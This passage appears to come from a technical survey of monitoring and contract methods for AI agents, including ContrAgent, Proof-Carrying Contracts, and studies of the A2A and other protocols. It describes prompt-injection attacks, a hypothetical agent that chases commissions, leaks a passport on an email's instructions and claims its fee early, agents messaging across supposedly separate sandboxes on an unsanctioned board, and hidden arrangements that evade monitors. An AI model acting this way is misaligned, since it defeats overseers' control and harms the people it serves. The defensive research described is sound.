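Agents can also all keep their contracts without making progress. The cautious buyer's contract assumes a receipt and guarantees payment, while S's assumes payment and guarantees a receipt. If the two deadlock, neither assumption is met, so neither agent has broken its contract, and under each contract the other party is at fault. The theory of culpability avoids this result by requiring contracts to be checked for compatibility before the session opens.

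### ContrAgent: verdicts on tool calls

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo's system, ContrAgent, applies these contracts to the tool calls of one agent. Its contracts combine simple tests, such as whether the agent called a certain tool or how large an amount is, with the operators "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". One contract requires an approval, forbids refunds before it and limits refunds to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent blocks the call before the tool runs.

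Assumptions may refer only to things the agent does not control, such as tool results, user input, permissions and the actions of other agents. ContrAgent tracks the assumption and the guarantee separately. After a partial run $u$, the contract has the value

$$
C(u) =
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if the assumption can no longer hold}\\
0 & \text{if the assumption can still hold but the guarantee cannot}\\
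e & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

A value of 1 means the environment is at fault, 0 means the agent is at fault, and $e$ means neither has definitely failed.

Some verdicts stay open until the session ends. If the agent must send a confirmation after every refund, a missing confirmation is not yet a violation, because the agent could still send it. ContrAgent reminds the agent of such duties at the end of the session, and if the confirmation still doesn't come, the value becomes 0. An agent that can keep its session open can therefore delay the verdict.

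A verdict against the agent for breaking its guarantee is also reversed if the assumption fails later in the same run. The final value is then 1, and both failures are attributed to the environment. Xiao and colleagues note that attribution remains conditional when an assumption depends on later observations.

When ContrAgent stops a call, it can block it, redirect the agent to a safer action or ask a human. The agent's model receives the reason and, where possible, the required next step, such as checking the refund policy, so it can try again. ContrAgent can also withhold a tool result that violates an assumption, although this doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

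### How well ContrAgent worked

Xiao and colleagues ran ContrAgent live on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains. A written procedure permits some of the tasks and forbids others. The agent used gemini-2.5-flash.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
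| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the prompted agent stopped 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. The share of permitted tasks completed under ContrAgent fell to 68%, because ContrAgent does not make a weak agent more capable.

Xiao and colleagues compiled the contracts from the benchmark's own procedures, so the gate and the score largely share the same rules, as in the airline tests of Concordat. The 98% is therefore not a general detection rate. When they replayed the same contracts over 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models, ContrAgent caught about 75%. It caught 54.7% of 95 unsafe runs from gemini-2.5-flash, the model in the live test. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that the contracts did not cover. ContrAgent raised false alarms on under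 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models.

In a replay of recorded attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool outputs contain an attacker's instructions, ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. The legitimate targets for each task in its contracts came partly from the benchmark's reference solution, which a deployed agent would not have. A version that reached 1.7% had learned its contracts from the same attacks, so that figure does not show how well it would block new ones. Of the attacks that got through, 82% needed no malicious tool call, for example because they only changed the agent's written reply.

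On τ²-bench, a successor to the benchmark in Sikaroudi's airline tests, Claude 3.7 solved 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain. But it solved no task all four times without breaking a rule. This is mostly because of a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn, which Claude 3.7 broke in 97–99% of its successful runs. Without that rule, the rates of four rule-abiding successes are 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

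These tests measure how well ContrAgent judges the agent's behaviour, but not whether it is correct when it attributes a fault to the environment. That verdict distinguishes an assume-guarantee contract from an ordinary rule. Contracts that divide tasks among several agents remain future work. Two of the three researchers also list an affiliation with Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent grew out of.

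### Compliance with a stated probability

ContrAgent checks one run at a time, but an operator choosing an agent needs to know how often it will comply. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a probabilistic contract that lists preconditions, constraints on states and actions, and recovery steps. The agent must never break a *hard* constraint, such as "no receipt before payment", but may briefly break a *soft* one, such as "keep a professional tone", if it recovers.

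An agent *(p, δ, k)-satisfies* a contract over a session of fixed length if, once the preconditions hold,

$$
\begin{aligned}
&P(\text{all hard constraints hold at every step}) \geq p ,\\
&P(\text{whenever soft compliance drops below } 1-\delta \text{, it recovers within } k \text{ steps}) \geq p .
\end{aligned}
$$

Soft compliance is the share of soft constraints that the agent meets at a given step. With ten soft constraints, $p=0.95$, $\delta=0.1$ and $k=3$, the agent may break one soft constraint at any time. If it breaks more, then in at least 95% of sessions it must return to breaking at most one within three steps.

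Someone has to test whether an agent meets the target in the definition. To support $p \geq 0.95$ with 95% confidence, an operator needs 59 independent sessions without a failure, since $0.95^{59} < 0.05$. For $p \geq 0.99$, the operator needs 299. But the result applies only to sessions like those in the test, and an attacker would choose different ones.

Bhardwaj also calculates how much recovery can help. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, it gets through 100 steps without a lapse with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$. If recovery repairs 95% of lapses, the probability that no lapse goes unrepaired is at least

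$$
1 - 100 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.95 .
$$

Correcting a violation afterwards helps only with soft constraints. An agent can fix its tone in the next message, but it can't take back a receipt that the buyer already has.

### The drift bound

Bhardwaj uses *drift* for an agent's gradual departure from its contract and scores it from 0 to 1. The model of how the score $D$ changes is

$$
dD = (\alpha - \gamma D)\,dt + \sigma\,dW ,
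$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate at which the agent drifts by itself, $\gamma$ is the strength of the correction and $\sigma\,dW$ is random noise. The noise averages out, so from a starting value $D_0$ the mean is

$$
E[D(t)] = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma} + \Bigl(D_0 - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\Bigr)e^{-\gamma t} ,
$$

which settles at $\alpha/\gamma$. With $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, drift would level off at 0.1 on average.

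The mathematics is standard, but Bhardwaj assumes the equation rather than deriving it from how language models or contracts work. The equation requires constant rates and a correction that grows in proportion to drift. The theorem's condition $\gamma > \alpha$ also guarantees little, because it only keeps the mean below 1, and the score can't exceed 1 anyway.

The measurements don't clearly support the equation either. Under the equation, drift that starts below its long-run mean rises fastest at first and then levels off. In 12-turn sessions with GPT-5.2, drift instead stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by the last turn. Bhardwaj takes the results as confirmation because drift stayed below an alert threshold, but only longer sessions could show whether it levels off.

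### Could the baseline have detected anything?

Bhardwaj ran 1,980 sessions in which models acted as financial advisers. The main experiment covered seven models and 420 sessions. "Contracted" agents had the rules in their prompts and a monitor that could send an answer back for revision, while baseline agents had neither. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers against 12 constraints.

According to the abstract, contracted agents detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that the baselines "miss entirely". The baselines could not have detected any, because the study gave them no rules to check and no way to check them.

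In a fairer comparison, Bhardwaj also applied the same evaluator to the recorded baseline sessions and found only 0.00 to 0.30 soft violations per session. Taken at face value, the agents with contracts broke the soft rules far more often. Bhardwaj argues that contracts reveal violations that were already there, as a test suite reveals bugs, but the same evaluator found almost none in the baseline sessions. Either the contract made the agents behave worse or the evaluation treated the two groups differently, and the experiment does not show which.

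The results for hard constraints are more encouraging. Average compliance was 97.3% with contracts and 96.1% without, and the improvement was statistically significant for two models, Mistral Large 3 and Claude Opus 4.6. However, the monitor only logged hard violations without trying to correct them, so the gain may have come from the rules in the prompt.

Another experiment switched recovery off. The average number of soft violations and the average drift stayed exactly the same for all four models tested (6.07 and 0.084 for GPT-5.2). Bhardwaj describes these as separate sessions, so the averages should differ slightly by chance. An overall reliability score fell by about 0.21 without recovery, but recovery is part of that score. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that recovery reduces drift, the effect $\gamma$ stands for.

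Bhardwaj works for the consulting firm Accenture and has a patent pending on the framework. The code and benchmark are available only with intellectual property clearance, which makes independent checks harder.

### Five agents in a chain

When agents work in sequence, each agent's guarantee can supply the next one's assumption. Bhardwaj proves that the contracts of A and B combine into a contract for the chain from A to B under four conditions:

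- A's output has the type that B expects.
- A's guarantees, together with a check at the handoff, imply B's preconditions.
- B's rules forbid no action that A's rules allow.
- After any recovery by A, B's preconditions still hold.

The condition on rules is strict enough to exclude a sensible separation of powers. If P may transfer money and S may not, the chain from P to S fails the condition, even when both agents follow their own rules.

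For probabilities, Bhardwaj adds a fifth condition: once B has received valid input, its chance of complying must not depend on what happened inside A. If each of five agents complies with probability 0.95, the whole chain complies with probability

$$
0.95^5 \approx 0.774 .
$$

If five agents in a chain each succeed with probability 0.95, each of the four handoffs succeeds with probability 0.98, and failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability $0.95^5 \times 0.98^4 \approx 0.714$. The chain therefore fails in more than one run out of four, even though each agent fails in only one out of twenty.

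If the agents' failures are not independent, the probability for the five agents alone can be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.95. It is 0.75 if no two agents ever fail in the same run, since the five failure rates of 5% then add up to 25%, and 0.95 if all five always fail together. If a shared weakness makes agents fail in the same runs, the chain does better than the product, 0.774, because fewer runs contain a failure. Bhardwaj warns instead that the product may be too optimistic for agents that share a model. A voting group does worse when its agents fail together, because it can only outvote failures that are scattered across runs.

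The five figures of 0.95 also have to hold for the inputs that arise in the chain. An agent tested on tidy requests may comply less often when it receives another agent's valid but unusual output. None of Bhardwaj's live sessions used a chain. The composition tests used 50 synthetic records of a loan application, and the software found every violation the benchmark had marked.

### Limits on what agents may consume

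Bhardwaj contrasts this framework with the "Agent Contracts" of Ye and Tan (2026), which limit resources such as tokens, time and money. When an agent delegates work, the budgets it hands out must total no more than its own. A coordinator with 100,000 tokens can give five sub-agents 20,000 each, but they can't get more by delegating further.

Such a limit caps the total cost of a run whatever the agents decide, which the behavioural contracts do not guarantee. A payment agent that kept sending `working` would eventually exhaust its budget and stop, but the buyer would still have no receipt.

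### A proof with every call

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, aim for a guarantee that holds even if the agent is malicious. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through the tools in its contract. With each tool call it must supply a mathematical proof that the call complies with the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The untrusted agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, but the Airlock's check is comparatively easy.

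The Airlock itself writes the statement to be proved, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. Let $v$ be what the agent can see, $C(s)$ mean that state $s$ keeps the contract, and $D(i,s,s')$ mean that, according to the tool's model, call $i$ could lead from $s$ to $s'$. For a call that the model covers, the agent must prove

$$
\forall s\; \Bigl( \text{View}(s) = v \,\land\, C(s) \;\Rightarrow\; \forall s'\, \bigl( D(i,s,s') \Rightarrow C(s') \bigr) \Bigr) .
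$$

The call must be safe in every situation that the agent can't rule out, whatever the tool does. The world may change while the agent prepares its proof, so the proof must also cover a stated number of the Airlock's steps during that time.

In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a trip. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows the passport to go only to the consulate, and requires a rating of at least 7 out of 10 for every hotel. The agency's agent behaves badly:

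1. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses.
2. It requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same recorded 5.
3. It finds a hotel rated 8 and books it.
4. It reads an email with instructions to send the passport to a stranger's address. The Airlock refuses this call too, without having to recognise the attack.
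5. It claims its fee of €300 before the family has its visa, and the Airlock refuses. Once the visa arrives, the agent can prove that the job is done, and the Airlock releases the money.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's clauses hold at every moment from start to close, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. This is because the contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, and every permitted step preserves them. The proof needs only the first three assumptions in the table. The other assumptions extend the result from the Airlock's records to the world and to every possible agent.

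| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | The checker has a bug |
| The tool models include everything a call can do | A booking triggers a fee that the model leaves out |
| The Airlock starts and runs the contract correctly | It runs a different call from the one the agent proved safe |
| The records stay true | A hotel cancels a room that the record lists as confirmed |
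| The clauses are enough to protect the parties | The contract limits spending but omits a cancellation policy the family needs |
| The agent can't act outside the Airlock | The agent has access to another email account |

None of these assumptions requires the agent to behave well. If a clause is broken anyway, at least one of the first three assumptions must have failed. Ciliberto and colleagues propose making a party responsible for each assumption. Responsibility is again divided as in an assume-guarantee contract, except that the agent can no longer break its side.

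The protection still fails if the record is false. Suppose S runs in an Airlock and may send a receipt only if the record shows a payment. If the record comes from P's message and P falsely reports a payment, S can still produce a valid proof, and the Airlock sends the receipt. The hotel ratings have the same weakness, because they come from a language model that both parties chose in advance, and the contract treats its answers as true even if they are wrong.

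The Airlock handles an agent's failure to act better than an ordinary monitor does, because it can hold the buyer's money from the start. If the contract has a deadline and the agent does nothing, the Airlock starts the agreed termination, such as a refund, in time. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the bank completes the refund. The theorem also covers only one agent under one contract, so two agents in separate Airlocks could both keep their contracts and still wait for each other until their deadlines.

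## Harm done by agents that keep to the protocol

A seller S can quote a buyer B a price for goods S does not own, take the payment and send a valid receipt. B loses its money, but every message matches S's local type, so the monitor forwards them all, and an auditor who replays S's log finds no deviation.

Agents that keep to the protocol can still cause harm if the protocol lacks a rule it needs, if someone combines two protocols that each work alone, or if a permitted message is false. A designer can add a missing rule, but rules about messages cannot make their contents true.

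### Rules missing from the Agent2Agent protocol

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that Google introduced in April 2025 and the Linux Foundation now governs. A client agent uses A2A to find a remote agent, often at another company, and give it a task. The client cannot see how the remote agent works. The specification is written in ordinary prose and uses MUST, SHOULD and MAY to show how binding each requirement is.

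In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for harm that a participant could do while complying with version 1.0.0 of the specification. Their adversary follows every MUST and SHOULD and enables every optional safeguard. Each finding gives a run that the specification allows, a stated security goal that the run violates, and a missing rule that would have prevented the violation.

Language models first turned the specification into 929 formal statements, of which 283 describe changes of state. From these, the system built an automaton with 37 states and 76 transitions. A model then searched the automaton for harmful runs, and a further check tried to refute each one. The search produced 17 candidates and the check accepted 16. Three of the researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 11. Existing rules already prevented four of the others, and one was a duplicate. The confirmed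 findings fall into these groups:

| What the specification lacks | Findings |
|---|---|
| Grounds for trusting an agent's advertised skills and signing keys | 2 |
| Control over who may use shared data or go on receiving it | 3 |
| A record of whom an agent acts for, and limits on the authority it gathers, when agents delegate | 2 |
| Checks on delivered results and on the addresses that receive updates | 2 |
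| A way out of circular waiting or an endless pause | 2 |

A monitor built from this automaton would forward every message in all 11 cases.

For three findings, Lotfi and colleagues also built models that a program can check exhaustively within set limits. These findings concern who owns a stored conversation, whom a delegated task is for, and whether advertised skills are real. With only A2A's existing protections, each model had a run that violated the security goal. Adding the proposed rule removed that run.

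These results show that complying with A2A does not secure its stated goals, but not that any particular deployment is vulnerable. Lotfi and colleagues analysed the specification, not running systems. They also count a protection as missing if the specification vaguely leaves it to implementers, though a careful company may have added it. The results also do not show how many gaps remain. The reported F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision and recall, implies that the system found every real vulnerability, but only among the candidates it had produced itself.

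### Two protocols and a bridge

Harm can also occur when one protocol has a rule that a connected protocol lacks. Suppose S's company requires a person to approve every shipment to a customer, and the protocol between S and the warehouse includes that step. The warehouse uses a second protocol, which needs no approval, to move stock between its own buildings. If a program that connects the two protocols forwards S's order as a stock movement, the goods leave without approval even though both conversations follow their protocols.

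*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) calls the missing property *composition safety*, meaning that the security properties each protocol has alone must still hold when the protocols share infrastructure such as this bridge. Zheng and Zhang modelled five combinations of protocols, including one that pairs a protocol for using tools with a protocol for delegating tasks. In their model, the bridge has its own variables, which record whether a flaw in one protocol has contaminated it, whether it has passed on credentials, and whether its actions appear in an audit record.

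A model checker then tested 21 conditions. One requires that a contaminated bridge never gives an agent in the second protocol more capabilities than the agent was granted. The checker found violations of 20 conditions, and the remaining one holds by construction. The five conditions for chained tool servers, where one server passes requests to another, all failed. Zheng and Zhang describe this pattern as the most widely deployed.

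The count of 20 violations is weaker evidence than it seems. Zheng and Zhang write that analysing the protocols one at a time could not have revealed any of them, but the conditions they spell out concern the bridge or effects that cross it, and a model of one protocol has no bridge. The same paper also reports 33 violations in the protocols taken separately. Some of the combinations start from a flaw in one protocol, such as tool output that nobody checks for hidden instructions, so they don't show that two sound protocols can fail together. The two interleaved purchases are a better example of this, because each is free of deadlock on its own.

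The models contain only two or three agents. Their small size does not invalidate the violations found in them, but Zheng and Zhang have not yet published the full runs or confirmed them on real implementations.

A designer could prevent the unapproved shipment by making the bridge a participant in one larger protocol that requires approval before every shipment to a customer. Someone would then have to know and control both original protocols, which is unlikely if they belong to different companies.

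### Following a false item through later agents

When P reports a payment that the bank declined, the harm depends on what S does next. S may ship the goods or check its account first. Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, measure both steps: whether a misleading item gets past the point where it enters, and whether it then changes the outcome of the task. They separate two conditions for using an item $x$ to justify an action $a$:

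$$
\text{Authorised}(x,a) = \text{Valid}(x) \land \text{Allowed}(x,a)
$$

The protocol determines whether $x$ is valid, meaning that it has the right form and comes from an authenticated sender. Whether $x$ may justify $a$ depends on the task. For example, P can send a valid message approving a shipment without having the authority to approve it.

In one example, a coordinator asks a payment service whether a batch of payments has approval and passes the answer to an operator. In the harmful version, a participant describes its service misleadingly, so the coordinator may choose it as the source. The operator may then trust the answer and prepare the batch, or look for evidence and hold the batch.

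The benchmark has 975 pairs of tasks like this across five business fields and three protocols: A2A, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS). The harmless and harmful versions in each pair differ in one property that a legitimate participant controls. Liu and colleagues ran every pair with three models, for a total of 5,850 runs.

The table covers two of the five kinds of risk. "Content" means that returned material is presented as having authority it lacks, and "routing" means that a participant steers the task to a recipient or next step it had no right to choose. In each cell, the first figure is the share of items that got past their entry point, and the second is the share that changed the outcome among those that got past.

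| Risk and protocol | MiniMax-M3 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, A2A | 99% / 91% | 100% / 92% | 98% / 89% |
| Content, ANP | 92% / 19% | 97% / 7% | 89% / 13% |
| Content, BCS | 79% / 74% | 100% / 99% | 94% / 48% |
| Routing, A2A | 98% / 74% | 100% / 75% | 97% / 73% |
| Routing, ANP | 67% / 100% | 67% / 100% | 57% / 93% |
| Routing, BCS | 67% / 100% | 67% / 100% | 48% / 100% |

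On ANP, misleading content almost always got in but rarely did harm, because later agents asked for evidence or reinterpreted it. Misrouting succeeded less often, but later agents hardly ever corrected it. A test that measured only whether each attack got in would therefore have wrongly ranked misleading content as the greater risk.

Liu and colleagues suggest that content did little harm on ANP because the protocol authenticates the sender without giving the content any authority. They say the same is true of A2A and BCS, but content did far more harm on those protocols, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

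Some figures also do not fit the stated design. For example, each model ran 50 A2A pairs on identity risks, so the share of completed pairs could be 98% or 100%, but the paper reports 99.5%, 99.7% and 99.8%. Some rates for GPT-5.6 Terra have the same problem. The completion and entry rates for the other two models on ANP and BCS do fit, and the contrast on ANP appears even in those results alone.

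The harm was simulated, and the same model powered the agents and judged each outcome, so the judge may share the agents' errors. Five of the seven researchers list an affiliation with Ant Group, which developed BCS.

Liu and colleagues also tested how well a model could identify the responsible agent afterwards. With the protocols' own logs, its average F1 score was 29.7%, and on ANP it was zero. The average rose to 95.5% when the record also included which participant an agent had chosen, what material the agent had received, and where it first relied on that material. An operator who wants to trace false content therefore has to record how agents used messages as well as which messages they exchanged.

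Another experiment added a guard that checks whether an item has authority for its proposed use. For example, the guard may let an agent read a result but not treat it as approval for a payment. On finance tasks with MiniMax-M3, the share of items that got past their entry point fell from 86.1% to 53.8%, and the share of those that changed the outcome fell from 65.5% to 31.2%. The completion rate fell from about 99.8% to 95.1%. These figures need the same caution, because several completion rates with the guard are impossible for the stated number of pairs.

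### How far richer types help

A protocol can also restrict the values in its messages. Zhou, Ferreira and colleagues (2020), in *Statically Verified Refinements for Multiparty Protocols*, add *refinements* to session types, which are conditions that a value must satisfy and that can refer to earlier values. The accepted branch of the purchase could read:

```
S -> B : quote(q: int{q > 0})
B -> S : accept
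B -> P : pay(a: int{a = q})
P -> S : paid(r: int{r = q})
S -> B : receipt(text)
```

B must now pay exactly the quoted price, and P must report that price too, although it never saw the quote. Zhou and colleagues allow a protocol to require this. P's local type records that a quote $q$ exists without giving its value, and the type-checker can infer that P meets the condition if it repeats the amount it received from B.

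Bocchi, Lange and Tuosto (2011), in *Amending Contracts for Choreographies*, are stricter. They require every sender to know all the values that its obligation mentions, a property they call *history sensitivity*. B satisfies it because it received the quote, but P does not. One of their algorithms repairs the protocol by replacing $q$ in P's condition with a value that P knows, provided that the new condition still implies the old one. Here it can use $a$:

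$$
(a = q) \land (r = a) \;\Rightarrow\; (r = q) .
$$

They also require that no permitted value makes a later obligation impossible. Suppose the protocol limits payments to €120 but doesn't limit quotes. If S quotes €150 and B accepts, B has no permitted way to pay, so S has led B into a breach. Another of their algorithms can move the limit to an earlier message, here the quote.

These checks again depend on who runs the code. In Zhou and colleagues' system, a compiler proves that the sender's program meets the conditions, and the code it generates for the receiver assumes that they hold. If B is an unverified language model, P's program would accept a wrong amount as correct, so B's monitor would still have to check the amount at run time.

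Refinements relate values in messages to one another. The designer could add an `owns` field to the quote and require it to be true, but the compiler could then establish only that S's program sends "true". Type checking cannot establish that S owns the goods, just as the airline agent's keyword test could not establish what a customer had agreed to.

To check ownership, B needs a source other than S, such as a warehouse that signs its stock records. A condition could then require S's quote to match a signed record. B would have to trust the warehouse instead of S, which helps only if the warehouse has less reason to lie.

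### Channels that nobody declared

Every monitoring theorem assumes that all communication passes through the monitor, so none covers a sale that B and S settle by email. The assumption can fail even when an operator has tried to isolate the agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, counts about 1,200 of these agents, all in supposedly separate sandboxes.

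Larsen and colleagues move the monitor from the agent's machine to the network switch, which can close some of these routes. Agents may still pass messages through a shared file or a tool that both can write to. The operator therefore has to list everything each agent can read and write, and test the agents' isolation separately from the protocol.

Agents can also use a declared channel to make an undeclared arrangement. The purchase begins with a request that may contain any text, so an agent can include a private offer as easily as in an email. Replacing free text with a product number and a quantity would leave much less room for such an offer, but B could no longer describe what it wants in its own words, which is often why a company uses a language model. A judge who sees only ordinary messages cannot detect the arrangement either, and researchers on accountability found the same limit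 with hidden channels.

### The case for declaring a protocol anyway

Defenders of these methods can accept all of this and reply that a declared protocol leaves people less to check by other means. In the purchase with refinements, monitors can check the order of messages, the recipients and the amounts. People still have to check whether the bank moved the money, whether S owns the goods, and whether anyone made an arrangement elsewhere.

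The A2A study gives this reply some support. Once Lotfi and colleagues had written down a missing rule, a program could check its effect. The explicit automaton also seems to have helped them find the gaps. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification's text, it proposed nine attacks in two runs, and all nine failed the check, mostly because existing rules already excluded them. The comparison is small, with two text-only runs against five searches by the full system.

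The reply is weaker for false content, because declaring a protocol shows where the participants take facts on trust but does not reduce the number of those facts. In the purchase, S acts on P's word only when it receives `paid`, so the designer knows where to require a check of the bank account. But the protocol does not make anyone check, and S's monitor forwards the receipt either way.
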